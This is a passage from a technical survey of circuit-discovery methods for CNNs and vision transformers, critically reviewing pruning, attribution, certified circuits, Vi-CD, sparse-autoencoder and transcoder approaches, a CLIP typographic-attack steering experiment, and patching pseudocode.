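Here * is convolution, b(d) is a constant, and K(d, s) is a kernel, the small grid of weights that links channel s to channel d. A channel has no other inputs, so a researcher can work backwards from the target one layer at a time.

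*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a transformer's residual stream a shared communication channel. Through it, a neuron in block 2 can influence block 11 without going through any neuron in between. With 12 blocks, a circuit search would therefore have to consider all 66 pairs of blocks, rather than only the 11 pairs of neighbours. ResNets partly share this property, because each of their blocks also adds its output to its input.

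In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced a circuit by hand in InceptionV1, an early CNN. They found a channel that responds to cars and saw that its largest input weights came from channels for wheels, windows and car bodies. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) points out that this kind of circuit leaves out the car channel's other inputs and does not explain how the network detects wheels.

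### Pruning a network around one channel

Hamblin and colleagues automated the search by pruning. They choose a target channel and remove as many earlier kernels as they can while keeping the channel's activations similar. The score they settled on for a kernel is

S = average over the grid of |a · ∂f/∂a|

where a is the kernel's contribution at one location and f is the target channel's activation. This resembles attribution patching with zero as the reference value. They add up the scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, set the low-scoring kernels to zero and do not retrain the network.

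In tests on 60 channels from each of five CNNs, choosing kernels by this score or either of two other gradient-based scores preserved activations better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. One of the five was a version of AlexNet, another early CNN, trained to have many kernels near zero. In its last three convolutional layers, keeping half of the relevant kernels was enough for every channel's activations to correlate above 0.99 with the originals. When Hamblin and colleagues kept less than about 20%, some channels' activations were still preserved, but others degraded quickly.

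In the most striking case, Hamblin and colleagues cut the circuit for an AlexNet channel from 12,864 kernels to 13, and its activations still correlated highly with the original ones. The 13 kernels seem to detect a magenta dot, although the usual visualisation of the channel suggests something far more complex. Correlation is a lenient test, however, because it doesn't depend on scale. If a circuit's activations were all ten times too small, the correlation would be perfect, but later layers would receive a much weaker signal. Hamblin and colleagues also appear to have measured the correlation on the same photographs they used for scoring.

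They then separated the circuits behind a channel that responded to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders. Pruning with only the terrier images gave a circuit that kept the response to terriers and lost the response to metal, and pruning with only the metal images did the reverse. As a control, they split the mixed images randomly in half and pruned with each half, which gave nearly identical circuits. The channel's two responses therefore come from largely separate circuits, though both use the same kernels in the first layer.

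A second channel responded to circles. A circuit pruned to preserve the channel's response to an arc at one angle also responded to larger and smaller arcs, but not to arcs at other angles. Right-angled corners made the channel's activation negative, so some of its connections suppress the response to squares.

These circuits explain how the network computes a channel, but not whether the classifier uses it. *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025) looks for circuits that compute whole object categories instead.

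### Specifying a concept with a few images

Many concepts have neither a class nor a known channel. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, specify the concept with example images instead. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, works as follows:

1. Collect 25 to 100 images that share the concept.
2. Score every pair of units in neighbouring layers, and average the scores over the images.
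3. In the first layer studied, keep the k units with the most influence on the next layer. In each later layer, keep the k units that the chosen units influence most.
4. Go back and forth through the layers, choosing again each time, until the selection stops changing.

The score for unit m in one layer and unit n in the next is

score(m, n) = |a(m)| · ∂‖A(n)‖ / ∂a(m)

where a(m) is the activation of m and ‖A(n)‖ is the overall size of n's feature map. A unit with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.1, while one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1. The method therefore passes over units that are very active but have little effect on the next layer.

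With 100 photographs of cars and k = 5, it found all four units of the circuit Olah traced by hand, along with others that respond to cars. This match is a useful check, but the selected units might still have no effect on the network's output.

To test that, Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset called CatFish. Each image shows two ImageNet photographs side by side on a plain background, and each class is a pair, such as "tabby-pajama". They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 20 such classes and searched for each concept's circuit using 25 images that each showed the concept twice. They then set the circuit's units in its first layer to zero, recomputed the second layer, and restored the second-layer units outside the circuit. This cuts the flow of information within the circuit and leaves the rest of the network alone.

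Cutting a concept's circuit lowered accuracy on the classes containing that concept and slightly raised it on the others. Cutting the most active units instead had a smaller effect, and cutting units chosen at random or by the size of their weights had almost none. After Rajaram and colleagues cut the sports car circuit, the network could still recognize the loafer in images of a sports car and a loafer, but not the car. It divided its probability about equally among all the classes that include a loafer.

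CatFish is a favourable case, because the two concepts never overlap and the classes force the network to detect each one. CLIP was a harder test. Rajaram and colleagues used photographs of red and green traffic lights with the name of the opposite colour written on them. They used 50 images to find a circuit for text, then set its units to zero, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 3% to 87%. They tried several layers and circuit sizes but do not describe using separate images to choose among them, so 87% may be somewhat optimistic. They also call the edit minimally destructive but do not report CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs after the edit.

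The main limitation they name is that every layer contributes the same number of units, whether the concept needs two or fifty.

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) uses a simpler rule on single images. It first trains a mask that hides as much of the photograph as possible while preserving the prediction. It then keeps the channels in each layer that are most active on the masked image, and scores each connection by multiplying the size of its kernel by the activation of its source. In one photograph of a dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough to preserve the prediction, and the network's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. This supports the choice of pixels, which the training had optimised for this purpose, but it does not show that the selected channels are enough. The CatFish results also suggest that large activations are a weaker guide than activations combined with gradients.

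### Several circuits from one photograph

Rajaram's method merges everything that the example images share into one circuit. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, aim to separate the concepts in a single photograph. They start from each unit whose activation on the photograph is in its top 1% over the whole dataset, and work forwards. A unit in the next layer joins the circuit if it passes two tests:

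- **Sensitivity.** Its activation drops unusually far when the researcher sets the earlier unit to zero.
- **Shared images.** The images that activate the earlier unit most also appear among its own top images more often than is average for that layer.

The search includes the second test because a unit can depend strongly on an earlier unit that seems to represent something unrelated. The search repeats from each new unit until it finds no more connections. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it produced 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

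Kwon and colleagues applied the method to four CNNs and three transformers. For 100 random ImageNet photographs, they compared the average logit after removing the units in the circuits with the average logit after removing the same number of other units.

| Units removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Random units | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
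| Units outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| Units in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |

The circuits clearly contain units that matter. But the search starts from exceptionally active units, and zeroing a large activation is a bigger change than zeroing a typical one. A fairer control would remove equally active units from outside the circuits. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as evidence of faithfulness, but they tested only whether the network needs these units. They did not test whether the units are enough by running the network with only the circuit intact.

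Kwon and colleagues also removed connections in the last block of ResNet-50 in order of their scores. Rajaram's method gave slightly steeper curves, which means it ranked the connections slightly better. Kwon and colleagues respond that their own method separates concepts that Rajaram's combines.

In their most practical example, ResNet-50 classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. One circuit contained units that responded most strongly to images resembling soccer balls. Setting that circuit's activations to zero raised the schipperke logit, as did doubling the activations in a circuit for black, dog-like objects.

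### One neuron from every layer

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for a path of MLP neurons, one from each block. A ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks of 3,072 neurons, which gives about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible paths, so they build the path block by block. At each block, they add the neuron that gives the highest joint score with those already chosen, which reduces the search to 36,864 candidates.

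The joint score adapts integrated gradients. It moves all the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values w and averages the gradients of the correct class's probability p along the way:

score = Σ w(n) · average of Σ ∂p/∂w(l)

Both sums run over all the chosen neurons, whereas ordinary integrated gradients multiplies each neuron's value only by its own gradient. Suppose two neurons have values of 3 and 0 and constant gradients of 1 and 10. Moving them from zero to these values changes the output by 3, but the printed formula gives (3 + 0) · (1 + 10) = 33. An inactive neuron can thus raise a path's score just by having a large gradient.

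Wang and colleagues report that their paths influence predictions more than paths from earlier methods do, that images of one class tend to share a path, and that similar classes have similar paths. They also used the selected neurons to guide pruning and found that the pruned network kept much of its ability. These tests support the selection as a whole, whatever flaws the formula has.

The requirement of one neuron per block is harder to justify in a transformer. Wang and colleagues introduced it after scoring neurons separately in two networks with nearly the same architecture. One was trained on labels, and the other was first trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The most influential neurons in one network were in almost the opposite layers from those in the other. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that single-neuron scores miss how information flows. But the two networks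 may rely on different layers, and a method that takes one neuron from each block cannot show such a difference. The residual stream can also carry information past a block that contributes nothing to the prediction.

### Would other photographs give the same circuit?

All these searches depend on the images the researcher chooses. If three of 50 crocodile photographs also show a bird, the search may include a bird detector in the crocodile circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence by repeating the search on random subsets of the images.

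The main vision experiments start with 50 photographs of a class and delete each one with probability 0.6, which leaves 20 on average. They then run an ordinary search on the remaining photographs, and repeat both the deletion and the search 1,000 times. A unit enters the certified circuit only if a statistical test shows that the search would select it in more than 95% of such subsets.

The deletions also provide a guarantee. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs. That photograph is missing from 60% of the subsets anyway, and there the search gives the same result as before. The replacement can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, so a unit with more than 95% keeps more than 55%, still a majority. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the majority is safe against r changes as long as

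p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for r = 1 (0.6 ≥ 0.55) but not for r = 2 (0.36 < 0.55), so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced photograph out of 50. A deletion probability of 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 changes, but the search then needs far more photographs, because each subset keeps only about ten of every 1,000.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after such a change, but their proof shows only that no certified unit loses its majority. A unit that falls from 96% to 56% still has a majority but no longer passes the 95% threshold, so repeating the whole procedure on the changed photographs could produce a smaller circuit.

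The extra computation is modest. On ResNet-101, one class took 2.4 seconds rather than 1.0. The researchers score each photograph once and reuse the scores in all 1,000 subsets. Without this shortcut, one class took about 17 minutes. The shortcut depends on scoring photographs separately, so it would not help a search in which each removal affects the next score.

Anani and colleagues tested each circuit by setting all other channels to zero and measuring accuracy on images of the circuit's class. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes for ResNet-101.

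| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the best certified circuits were also smaller than the best ordinary ones, with 34% of the channels instead of 70%. Requiring only a simple majority of the 1,000 subsets gave lower accuracy than the 95% threshold, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. On ViT-B/16, however, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

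Like the single-class tests of Żukowska and colleagues, these accuracies do not penalise a circuit that favours its own class on every image. The jump from 7% to 94% on ImageNet-A makes such a bias likely, since a faithful circuit should also reproduce the network's mistakes. Anani and colleagues say the images in the last row show objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, so the 98% there cannot mean that the circuits recognised their class correctly. The ImageNet row also uses the same photographs for the search and the test.

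A stable circuit can also be a wrong explanation. If all 50 photographs of boats show water, the water detector will be in nearly every subset's circuit and will pass certification. Certification can also leave out units that the network uses. For "digital watch", it kept units that respond to watch faces and left out units that respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues treat the hand and wrist units as spurious, but if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an accurate account of the network has to include them. They caution that the guarantee applies only to the chosen images and the kind of change it covers, and they warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model.

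### What a list of units leaves out

A certified circuit with 34% of ResNet-101's candidate channels contains about 1,290 channels. By definition, it also includes every connection between them, which gives roughly 310,000 pairs in neighbouring stages. It does not show which of these connections matter, or whether the wheel channel supports or suppresses the car channel. Hamblin's method does better here because it prunes individual connections. Granular Concept Circuits assign a strength to each connection but count only positive effects, so they would miss the connections that stop the circle detector from responding to corners.

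The other problem is that one unit can respond to several concepts. If a terrier circuit includes a channel that also detects metal cylinders, setting that channel to zero impairs the detection of both, and the circuit's list of channels doesn't show this. *PURE* (2024) uses circuits to split such neurons into purer features. Searches based on sparse autoencoder features instead replace neurons with units that should each represent one concept.

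Neurons and channels are already part of the network, so researchers can search for circuits without first training an autoencoder. The search also needs little compute or data. Hamblin and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card, and Rajaram and colleagues needed at most 100 images per concept. A person can inspect the resulting circuit by looking at the photographs that activate each unit most. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections in Granular Concept Circuits appropriate.

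Such inspection catches obvious failures, such as a bird detector in a crocodile circuit, but plausible pictures are weak evidence that a circuit describes how the network works. The top photographs show only a unit's strongest responses, and the second test for Granular Concept Circuits selects units because their top photographs overlap, so it is unsurprising that people find the units related. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the same concern about pruned circuits in language models. Since these searches take seconds, a researcher has time to intervene on new photographs afterward, removing the supposed wheel channels and checking that the logits for cars fall much further than those for dogs.

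## Circuits made of connections and learned features

A list of important neurons or channels leaves out how they pass information to one another and what that information represents. To study how information is passed, Żukowska and colleagues search for the important connections between attention heads and MLPs. Kim and colleagues build circuits from sparse autoencoder features to address what the information represents.

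### The graph of heads and MLPs

Żukowska's method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), adapts ACDC, a language-model method that removes connections one at a time. Vi-CD's graph has a node for the input, each attention head, each MLP and the logits. As in EAP, the connection from node u to node v is the term that u adds to v's input.

A transformer with 12 blocks of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, has 32,491 such connections if each head's query, key and value count as separate receivers. Vi-CD instead gives each block one attention-input node, which sums the earlier outputs and passes the result to all 12 heads. The heads still send their outputs separately. This leaves 870 connections into attention-input nodes, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits, or 2,041 in total. The smaller number makes the search practical, but Vi-CD cannot keep a connection for one head and remove it for another in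 the same block. It also cannot show whether a connection changes where a head attends or what it copies.

During the search, connections inside the candidate circuit carry activations from the clean photograph, and all others carry activations from the ForAug version with the object removed:

input to v = Σ r(u, clean) over circuit connections + Σ r(u, corrupted) over the others

Here r(u) is the output of component u. If r(u, clean) were always the stored output from the clean run, removing an early connection could never affect the logits, so the method presumably recomputes each output from the component's patched input, as ACDC does.

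### The search on a two-block network

Each block of the following toy network has two heads and an MLP. M2 writes 3 if the signals from A2 and B2 add up to at least 2, and otherwise writes 0.

| Component | Responds to | Clean output | Corrupted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A1 | Stripes | 2 | 0 |
| Head B1 | Grass | 1 | 1 |
| MLP M1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Heads A2 and B2 | Signal from A1 | 2 each | 0 each |
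| MLP M2 | Signals from A2 and B2 | 3 | 0 |

The zebra logit is M2 + B1 + 0.05 · A1, which gives 4.1 for the clean image and 1 for the corrupted one. The search starts at the logits, works backwards, and removes any connection whose removal lowers the logit by less than 0.5.

1. **Logits, seven incoming connections.** Removing the one from M2 lowers the logit by 3, so it stays. Removing the one from A1 lowers it by only 0.1, and removing the others has no effect. The connection from B1 goes because grass gives the same output in both runs.
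2. **M2, six incoming connections.** Removing the one from A2 has no effect because B2 still supplies a signal of 2. After that, removing the one from B2 lowers the logit by 3, so it stays.
3. **Attention input of block 2, four incoming connections.** Only the one from A1 matters.
4. **M1, three incoming connections.** None matters.
5. **Attention input of block 1, one incoming connection.** It carries the stripes, so it stays.

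The circuit contains four of the 21 connections and gives a logit of 4.0. If the search had tested B2 before A2, the circuit would have included A2 instead. The two possible circuits share three of their five distinct connections, so their Jaccard similarity (shared connections divided by all distinct connections) is 0.6.

### Small circuits, tested on one class

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and on a CLIP model with 32-pixel image patches. They used 128 correctly classified photographs per class and set thresholds intended to retain more than 80% of performance. Their main text mentions circuits for every ImageNet class, but an appendix lists thresholds for only 20 classes, so the experiments probably covered far fewer than all 1,000.

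On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits classified images of their target class almost perfectly with under 10% of the connections, or about 200 by the count above. EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, needed roughly ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Using three, five or ten blends made little difference. Plain EAP did little better than removing connections at random. On CLIP, Vi-CD again needed far fewer connections than the gradient methods.

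The toy network suggests one reason for the gap. In the full network, removing either A2 or B2 alone has no effect, and small changes to their outputs don't change M2. A method that scores every connection once from the clean-run gradient would therefore discard both, and the remaining circuit would no longer recognize the zebra. Vi-CD measures effects again after each removal, so it keeps one of them.

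Noisy gradients may explain some of the rest. Żukowska and colleagues do not mention using LibraGrad, which greatly improved the feature circuits discussed earlier. Their tenfold advantage may therefore be smaller against a corrected version of EAP-IG. Vi-CD also requires many more runs, because it must patch connections individually.

### Would a zebra circuit recognise a horse?

A circuit that output "zebra" for every image would pass the accuracy test. The search could favour such circuits because its objective is to preserve the target logit, regardless of how high the other logits rise.

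Another experiment partly addresses this. Żukowska and colleagues took CLIP circuits for the ten classes of Imagenette, a set of easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and kept those with over 80% accuracy. For each pair of classes, they formed eight unions, each combining a circuit for one class with a circuit for the other, and tested them on images of both classes. They report that the unions could classify these images without further training, and they include a plot comparing the unions with random circuits of similar size.

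If the two classes have the same number of images, a union that always gave the same answer could score at most 50%. Higher accuracy would show that the union responds to the image, but not that each circuit can reject the other class on its own. The connections outside the union also carry activations from the inpainted photograph, whose background may reveal the class. For example, anglers often appear in photographs of tench but not of churches. The random circuits receive the same background, so they are an important control for this.

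The classes are also easy to tell apart. Testing the zebra circuit alone on horses, or the Pembroke corgi circuit on Cardigan corgis, would address the objection more directly. The researchers found that the two corgi circuits share many more connections with each other than with the revolver or tench circuits. This suggests the circuits reflect some similarities between classes, but does not show that they can distinguish the breeds.

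They also searched for circuits using images from two classes at once. Most connections in these circuits had appeared in at least one circuit for each class. They conclude that the network reuses the same pathways to tell the classes apart. But they pooled the connections from all runs for each class, which makes overlap more likely, and they do not report how much random circuits would overlap.

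### Redundancy or noise?

Searching again with different photographs of the same class gives a somewhat different circuit. Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches per class, each with 128 photographs, and found Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. Circuits of equal size with these similarities share 75% to 89% of their connections. Two random selections of 10% of the connections would have a similarity of only about 0.05. They also report that 34.5% of connections, presumably counting only those selected at least once, appeared in at least 90% of runs.

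The researchers interpret the differences as redundancy in the network, where several overlapping circuits can do the same job. The toy network shows how this could happen. But an effect close to the threshold can also fall on either side of it depending on which photographs are used. The researchers note that small differences between runs can build up during the search.

Their other results fit a mixture of the two explanations. Similarity increased steadily as they raised the number of photographs from 8 to 128. This could be because larger samples make the measured effects less noisy, make the search choose more consistently between redundant routes, or both. Connections from attention heads were the least stable in both networks, perhaps because heads can replace one another or because their individual effects are small.

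Testing the core, the connections that appear in nearly every run, is one way to tell the explanations apart. If the core works as well as the full circuits, the remaining connections are mostly unnecessary. If it fails but every full circuit works, they probably provide alternative routes. In the toy network, the core of three connections fails because it includes neither A2 nor B2. Żukowska and colleagues compare the cores of different classes but do not report the accuracy of a core on its own.

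*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in language models. It uses ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Most of the differing connections were therefore unnecessary for the task, although redundancy may still explain why the search kept them.

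If image circuits behave the same way, keeping only the connections selected in most runs would give a smaller, more stable circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend this, and they warn against treating a structural difference between circuits as evidence of a different mechanism. A researcher comparing corgi and revolver circuits should therefore run each circuit on the other class's images too.

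### Steering CLIP away from written words

Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to stop words written on photographs from misleading CLIP. They found these circuits with the image pairs described earlier, in which the clean image contains the word. For each component that sends information through the circuit, they then

1. scaled its activations with and without the text to the same length;
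2. averaged the difference over pairs of images to get a direction v at each position;
3. removed some of that direction from the component's output h on new images.

The last step is

h(new) = h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / |v|²

and α sets the strength. If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), a strength of 1 gives (0, 4) and a strength of 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). An output of (−3, 4) stays the same because it points away from the text direction.

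The table gives ImageNet results before and after steering, averaged over the attack words.

| Type of text | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 39.1% → 2.8% |
| Many small copies | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 39.4% → 1.6% |
| Around the border | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 39.5% → 3.1% |

The researchers chose the steering strength to reduce attack success by about 90%, so the loss of accuracy is the more informative result. For large text, steering lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.2 percentage points and recovered 15.3 points on photographs with text. Steering with border-text circuits lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.2 points.

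The three starting values in the last column are suspiciously similar, at about 39%. In the researchers' separate test of the attacks, those using the 12 words with individual steering results succeeded on average 39% of the time as large text, 61% as many small copies and 67% around the border. The steering tests may therefore all have used large text, with only the circuits coming from different types of writing. If so, the results show that the circuits transfer to large text, but the other two attacks remain untested.

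The controls support the choice of components. Steering the same number of random connections reduced accuracy about as much but had a weaker and less consistent effect on the attacks. Steering only connections outside the circuit did not meaningfully reduce attack success until accuracy had fallen sharply, and sometimes increased it.

Random connections had a larger effect in a test of image-to-caption retrieval. The benchmark, RoCOCO, adds words such as weapon names to captions and measures how often CLIP matches an ordinary photograph with a manipulated caption. Steering with the circuits for three types of gun cut the rate of these mismatches from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%. Steering with random connections cut it to between 8.8% and 9.2%, so about 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

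The steering experiments provide less evidence for the exact connections. Żukowska and colleagues describe changing a sender's output, which would affect every later component that receives it, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuit accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all outgoing connections from the selected senders than when they kept only the selected connections.

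### A network of learned features

A researcher can know that head 4 sends information to a later MLP without knowing what the information represents. Kim and colleagues describe the residual stream at each layer with a sparse autoencoder. For each token, the autoencoder computes the activations of many learned features, keeps the k largest, and uses them to reconstruct the token. An error term holds what the reconstruction misses. In the resulting graph, which they call the residual replacement model, each node is a feature or an error term, and connections link nodes in neighbouring layers.

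The circuit for an image starts with the k features in the last layer that matter most to the target class. The k features in the layer before with the most influence on those already selected are then added, and this repeats back to the first layer. Influence is estimated with the gradient method described earlier, which averages over tokens and uses median reference values.

They test the circuit in three ways. With m as the target logit minus the mean logit,

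faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that every feature has its median value. Completeness applies the same formula to the network after removing the circuit, so a low value means that the prediction depends on the circuit. Causality measures how much the selected features in later layers fall when the researchers ablate the selected features in an earlier one.

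The table gives results for a supervised ViT-B/16 on 1,500 images, averaged over circuit sizes. Higher values are better in every column.

| How features were chosen | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Rajaram's method | 56.3% | 92.5% | 57.2% |
| By influence on all later features | 64.9% | 94.2% | 46.9% |
| By influence on selected features | 74.2% | 93.4% | 48.6% |

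The gradient correction discussed earlier then raised faithfulness to 94.1% and 1 − completeness to 99.6%. Kim and colleagues wrote their own version of Rajaram's method because its code was not public, and they do not say whether they corrected its gradients. If they did not, the fairer comparison for faithfulness is 74.2% against 56.3%, a smaller but still substantial lead.

The completeness test is so easy that it can't distinguish good circuits from excellent ones. Random circuits scored 78.1% on this network and 90.1% on DINOv2, because removing almost any large set of features damages the prediction. The causality result is more informative. Rajaram's method selects features that strongly affect one another, but the lower faithfulness of its circuits shows that these aren't necessarily the features that matter most to the output.

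### From green and round to "Granny Smith"

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, Kim and colleagues found mainly features for green in the early layers. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6, features for round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9. The same method can explain an internal feature instead of a class. In one example, colour-contrast features led to a line detector, which led to a curve detector, much as in InceptionV1.

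The circuits can also reveal misleading cues. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and in one such photograph, the circuit linked features for graffiti, containers and wheels to a feature for freight cars. For seven classes with known misleading cues, Kim and colleagues ablated a feature that represented the cue, then measured how well the network separated images of the real object from images with only the cue. The score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

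This is good evidence for the selected features because each came from a single photograph but helped on other images. A method that analysed each class's full training set reached 0.917, only slightly better. But the experiment does not test the connections, because removing the graffiti feature could help regardless of which connections carry its effect.

### What the simplified graph leaves out

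A connection between two neighbouring layers covers everything a transformer block does. A feature may remain in the residual stream, an attention head may copy it from another token, or an MLP may compute a new feature from it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their graph captures attention and MLPs only indirectly.

In the Granny Smith circuit, many of the strongest connections seem to be the same feature persisting from one layer to the next. For all but three pairs of neighbouring layers, the strongest connection joined the two features with the most similar directions. In two of the exceptions, layers 0 to 1 and 8 to 9, the error term appeared to contribute substantially to the next feature. A circuit can therefore depend on information that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

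Averaging over tokens hides position as well. Suppose one photograph shows a green apple and another shows a red ball on a lawn. Both photographs activate features for "green" and "round", but only the apple has both properties in the same place. The averaged graph cannot show whether the network uses this difference. Vi-CD has a similar limitation, because its nodes are heads and MLPs with no record of position.

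| | Vi-CD | Residual replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Heads and MLPs | Learned features and error terms |
| Connections | From any component to any later one | Between neighbouring layers |
| Measure of influence | Real patched runs | Corrected gradients |
| Reference value | The same photograph without the object | Median over the dataset |
| Main information missing | What a connection represents | Which head or MLP passes it on |

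### Was Vi-CD the first?

Żukowska and colleagues claim to introduce edge-based circuit discovery in vision transformers, where an "edge" is a connection in the graph. They do not cite Kim and colleagues, who presented "edge-based discovery" at NeurIPS 2025. Hamblin's 2022 pruning method also removed individual connections, but from CNNs.

The claim holds in a narrower sense. Kim's method uses connection strengths to choose features, but removes whole features in its tests. Vi-CD removes individual connections between components and tests the network with only the selected ones intact. Żukowska and colleagues appear to be the first to do this in a vision transformer, but not the first to use connections to find its circuits.

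### Transcoders

A transcoder could fill part of the gap between these methods. Like a sparse autoencoder, it represents activations with a few active features, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore approximate what the MLP does, and researchers can test the approximation by replacing the MLP with the transcoder.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested this on CLIP image encoders. Their cross-layer version predicts each MLP's output from the features z of that layer and all earlier ones:

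ŷ(j) = Σ z(i) · W(i → j), summed over layers i up to j

The table gives accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet for the encoder with 32-pixel image patches.

| MLPs replaced | Tokens affected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.4% |
| All 12 | CLS only | 80.9% |
| Last five | All | 80.4% |
| Last nine | All | 75.4% |
| All 12 | All | 68.9% |

Replacing the later MLPs caused little or no loss, but errors accumulated when the researchers also replaced the early ones for all tokens. With 16-pixel image patches, the loss was smaller, from 84.3% to 80.9%. Ordinary transcoders, which use only features from the same layer, gave similar results.

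The result for the CLS token alone is less impressive than it looks, because the image-patch tokens keep their real MLPs and attention still passes information from them to the CLS token. Ablating the CLS token's MLP outputs for comparison would show how much the transcoders contribute. Chatzoudis and colleagues also measure which layers contribute to the final MLP output, but they do not trace circuits between individual features. Their transcoders do not explain attention, which the researchers name as a subject for future work.

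In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) use ordinary transcoders to trace the circuits by which CLIP and DINO encoders recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face with flames. They report that colours and simple shapes dominate the early layers and that objects such as fire appear before the abstract concept. The networks process icons with written words by a different route. Interventions suggest that the intermediate features contribute to recognising the concept.

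The circuits leave out part of the computation. Ding and colleagues build one for each image, average activations over the image patches and keep only positive connections. They then divide the credit for each feature among its remaining inputs in proportion to their strength. If a feature receives contributions of 3, 1 and −3.5, the first input gets 75% of the credit and the circuit omits the third, even though it cancels most of the signal from the other two.

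The feature labels may also be inaccurate. A language model listed the visible concepts in each icon, and the researchers labelled features by how strongly their activations correlated with those lists. For a given icon, a feature can receive only labels that the language model listed. A feature that responds to sharp orange edges might therefore get the label "fire" if the list contains no better description. The researchers trained the transcoders on ImageNet photographs, so the transcoders may also approximate the network less accurately on icons.

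Researchers can keep position information in a transcoder circuit. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for the model Gemma 3, using a separate node for each active feature at each layer and position. The resulting graphs can be very large. For a single image, a vision transformer with 12 layers, 197 tokens and 128 active features per token at each layer would have 302,592 active features before pruning.

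## Software for interpreting vision transformers

Every method that looks inside a network has to read or change activations while the network runs. PyTorch, the framework used for most of these networks, allows this through hooks, which are functions that the researcher attaches to parts of the network. PyTorch calls a hook each time the part it is attached to computes its output, and the hook can store that output or replace it.

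Hooks alone are awkward to use because the same activation has different names in different implementations of a vision transformer, and some activations have no name at all. For example, an attention layer usually combines its 12 heads in a single multiplication, so the output of one head never appears separately. An interpretability library has to give every activation a consistent name, store the activations from one run, replace any of them in another run, and compute gradients for attribution patching.

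### A patching experiment in pseudocode

The example uses a ViT-B/32, which has 12 blocks and 50 positions. Position 0 is the CLS token, and positions 1 to 49 are the image patches. The two photographs show a corgi and a cat on the same sofa.

```
model     = load("ViT-B/32")
clean     = preprocess(corgi photo)
corrupted = preprocess(cat photo)
metric(logits) = logits[corgi] - logits[cat]

clean_logits, stored = model.run_and_store(clean)
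corrupted_logits     = model.run(corrupted)
gap = metric(clean_logits) - metric(corrupted_logits)

for block in 1 to 12:
    for position in 0 to 49:
        new_value = stored["residual stream", block, position]
        patched_logits = model.run(corrupted,
            replace "residual stream", block, position with new_value)
        score[block, position] =
            (metric(patched_logits) - metric(corrupted_logits)) / gap
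```

The loop takes 600 patched runs. The last row of results also tests the code. After block 12, the classifier reads only the CLS token, so position 0 must score 1 and the other 49 positions must score 0. Any other result means the code has a bug.

Attribution patching replaces activation patching's loop of forward passes with one backward pass from the metric in the corrupted run. This fails if gradients are off, and many libraries turn them off by default to save memory when they store activations.

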